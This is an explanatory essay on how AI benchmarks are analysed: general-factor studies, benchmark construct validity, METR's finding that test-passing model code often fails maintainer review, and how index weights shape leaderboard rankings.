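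Researchers need a rule for how many components or factors to keep. One common rule keeps those with a variance above 1, the variance of a single test. Another, parallel analysis, keeps those with more variance than random data of the same shape would produce. The second component in the example fails both rules, although the example contains two distinct subjects. When researchers report that they retained one factor, there may still be others that were too weak to pass the rule.

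### One factor or several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied these methods to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The second had a variance of 0.91, below the 1.57 threshold from parallel analysis, so Zhu retained one factor.

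The first component's 79.4% share of the variance adds little to the fact that the benchmarks correlate. Their average rank correlation was 0.79, and if twelve tests all correlated at exactly 0.79, the first component would explain about 81% of the variance.

Earlier studies disagree on the number of factors. Among those Zhu cites, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 591 models, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models. The studies used different tests and different rules for deciding how many factors to keep, so we can't tell from their counts how many abilities models have.

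Zhu mainly asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use, measure something that academic tests don't. The four include GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. To pass the structural test, the economic benchmarks had to form a separate factor after an adjustment for release date. They failed because parallel analysis again retained only one factor.

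The second test was a prediction:

1. Set aside one economic benchmark.
2. Summarise each model's results on the other eleven, either as an average or as three factors.
3. Use each summary to predict scores on the missing benchmark, for models that played no part in fitting the prediction.
4. Compare the errors.

The average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by about a sixth, which is unlikely to be chance. The three factors did better with the linear methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

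The two tests can give conflicting results without either being wrong. In the invented example, the average of the other three tests explains 61% of the variation in the second coding test. Weighting those three tests separately raises this to 82%, even though both retention rules keep only one component.

The prediction test doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, since three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. Zhu also left the remaining economic benchmarks among the predictors, so testing whether economic benchmarks contain information that academic tests lack would require withholding all four together.

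### Why a common factor need not be one ability

Scores on tests of unrelated abilities can correlate because developers improve both abilities over time. Suppose that each model's score on each of two tests is a shared time trend plus an independent deviation with a variance of 1. If the models span several years and the trend has a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the models all come from the same few months and the trend has a variance of only 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, even though the abilities are just as unrelated as before.

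Epoch warns that the wide range of models it compares affects its correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Tests run only on recent models are more likely to disagree on the ranking.

In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. To measure that factor's share of the shared variance after adjusting for date, Zhu extracted three factors, since a single factor would hold 100% by definition. The adjustment lowered the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to +33 points, so its size is very uncertain. Release date also reflects real progress, because later models have better data and training methods.

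Model size has a similar effect. Zhu cites an earlier analysis in which removing the estimated effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Size may improve a general ability or many separate skills at once, and we cannot tell which from scores alone.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want many abilities, so developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds as long as developers kept investing. If investment slowed, the scores would differ, because in the contingent world skills that nobody paid to improve would stop improving.

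Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers haven't trained for and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the developers trained for.

### What "Claudiness" shows about equal scores

Epoch ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI. The first component had positive weights on every benchmark listed and accounted for about half the variance. The second component is evidence that models with similar overall scores can differ in a consistent way. It had positive weights on tests of agents, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on some tests of vision and on FrontierMath Tier 4.

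The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, which explains the nickname. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of the single-scale model behind the ECI. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

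The second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch had filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. Epoch's data end with GPT-5, so the component can't be assumed to describe current models. Claude Fable 5 later solved 88% of the corrected Tier 4 problems, so it does not appear weak in mathematics. If Anthropic chose to improve mathematics, that would fit Epoch's view that a model's strengths and weaknesses partly reflect its developer's priorities.

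The second component is constructed to be uncorrelated with the first, so a buyer who knows only a model's overall level learns nothing about its position on the second. Suppose one model is 1.5 standard deviations above average at coding and 0.5 above average at mathematics, and another is the reverse. They tie on the first component of the invented example, but a software company should prefer the one that is better at coding.

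### Does a test measure what its name promises?

A general factor also makes it harder to tell what a particular benchmark measures. Social scientists check the construct validity of a test in several ways. Convergent validity means its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. Predictive validity means the scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test, such as job performance.

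Benchmark designers often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. According to Zhu's summary, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. A benchmark without such evidence may still be valid, but its users have to assume that it is.

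In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to carry out convergent and discriminant checks. Of these benchmarks, 17 were meant to measure capabilities and 39 aspects of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting had disturbed the rankings, which left 48.

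The researchers used two measures, the rank correlation between benchmarks and a test based on answers to individual questions. For the second, they held back a fifth of the results for each pair of benchmarks and predicted them twice, once using a single ability for each model and once using a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, the two benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

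Scores on the capability tests were correlated, but the tests did not measure distinct abilities, except for summarisation. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests. Accounting for separate abilities improved predictions by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge test, compared with 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

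Safety tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with other tests of the same concept. In several groups, including ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the tests correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative.

Tests of over-refusal did measure something distinct. They are meant to catch models that refuse harmless requests, which a refusal test would miss. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, and allowing for separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062. A single safety score that averaged the two could give the same mark to a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little.

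BBQ is labelled a test of social bias, which is misleading because its score also depends on how well a model reasons. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a better score may show only that the new model reasons better.

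A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by a language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Some of the apparent agreement on safety may therefore reflect the preferences of the model marking the answers.

These findings don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks, and separate abilities would also correlate in the contingent world. Safety tests may agree only weakly just because a word such as "bias" covers several kinds of behaviour that needn't occur together. The results do show that a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it adds to the other benchmarks.

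### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Correlations between benchmarks do not measure predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. In software, one such outcome is whether a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, would merge a model's code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' automatic tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 solutions, one per task, and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and most had poor documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, compared with 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do one of the tasks from scratch. Four solutions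 is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing solutions were ready to merge, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four was.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 human changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If the maintainers accepted a model's solutions on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%.

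After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported fault.

METR calculated its margins of error as if the 68% were exact, so they understate the uncertainty in the adjustment. With 47 human changes, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The gap in the whole study is too large to be explained by this uncertainty alone.

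The study also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, which would mean that SWE-bench Verified increasingly overstates usefulness. But when METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, well within its margin of error.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas people usually revise their work. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompts might have fixed many of the problems, so part of the gap comes from elicitation. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is for later models.

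Its results also complement OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found tests that reject valid solutions. The same benchmark can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and a model's overall pass rate doesn't show which error is larger.

A maintainer's decision to merge a change isn't a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

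Some testers now try to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks created by more than 20 open-source developers, who also defined what they would accept in their own projects. Cognition says the benchmark wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. The company sells a coding agent, so this claim needs an independent check.

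### When the weights choose the winner

Adding more kinds of test to an index seems an obvious remedy for its blind spots. But a more diverse set of tests gives a less stable ranking, a trade-off that Zhang and Hardt described in 2024. Take three invented models and three tests:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Long documents | Equal weights | Mathematics counts double | Long documents count double |
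|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 66 | **72.0** | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| B | 62 | 88 | 63 | 71.0 | **75.3** | 69.0 |
| C | 64 | 61 | 85 | 70.0 | 67.8 | **73.8** |

Each of the three models wins under a different, defensible set of weights. If A had led on every test, it would have ranked first under any weights, and the extra tests would have added nothing to the ranking.

Averaging ranks instead of scores causes another kind of instability. Suppose a leaderboard has two models, A and B, and A has the better average rank because it beats B on two of three tests. Then two weaker models join. They come last on the first two tests, but on the third they finish behind B and ahead of A, which drops from second to fourth. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B has the better average even though neither model has changed.

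Scores on real benchmarks correlate strongly, so reweighting the benchmarks will rarely put an old, weak model ahead of a new, strong one. The weights matter when models are close. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale, which equals roughly four months of progress at the usual rate. Which of these models ranks first may depend on the publisher's choice of tests and weights.

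### What one index is good for

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They chose it as the simplest way to link benchmarks from different years, because old and new models have seldom been evaluated on the same ones. On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

They also tested the scale on an outside measure, METR's time horizons. They used 60% of the models to fit a formula that converts capability into a time horizon, then used the formula to predict the horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few single benchmarks beat the scale, but each had results for at most 13 of the models.

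Part of this success arises because almost everything has improved with time. Zhu's results suggest that an index captures more than this trend. Release timing and size explained 46% of the variation in economic scores, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether the general factor is one ability or many, as long as whatever drives it continues.

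Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, which helps estimate results that nobody has measured yet.

It is harder to tell from a single number whether progress is accelerating. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, points out that a scale can put models in the right order while the distances between them mean nothing. Progress on Ho and colleagues' scale is roughly a straight line, but it becomes exponential when their own formula converts it into time horizons, with a doubling about every four months. Changing scales this way doesn't affect a forecast of when models will reach a certain level, but it may change whether progress is speeding up.

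An index helps a buyer mainly to draw up a shortlist of models. In an average, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, but in many jobs it doesn't. Jo and Wilson describe an alternative from educational testing, in which a task may require all of several skills. Suppose a job needs two independent skills. One model succeeds at them 90% and 30% of the time, and another succeeds at each 60% of the time. Both average 60%, but the first model completes the whole job 27% of the time and the second 36%. A buyer can find this difference only by testing the shortlisted models on the job itself.

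An index is even less suitable for deciding that a model is safe, because the danger may come from a single ability. If an index averages ten tests and a model's score on a test of weapons-related biology jumps from 20% to 70%, the index rises by 5 points, just as if the model had improved by 5 points on every test. A rise in the index is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities again. Those tests are still needed when the index is low, since a developer or an attacker can train a model with modest general abilities to be unusually good at one dangerous task.
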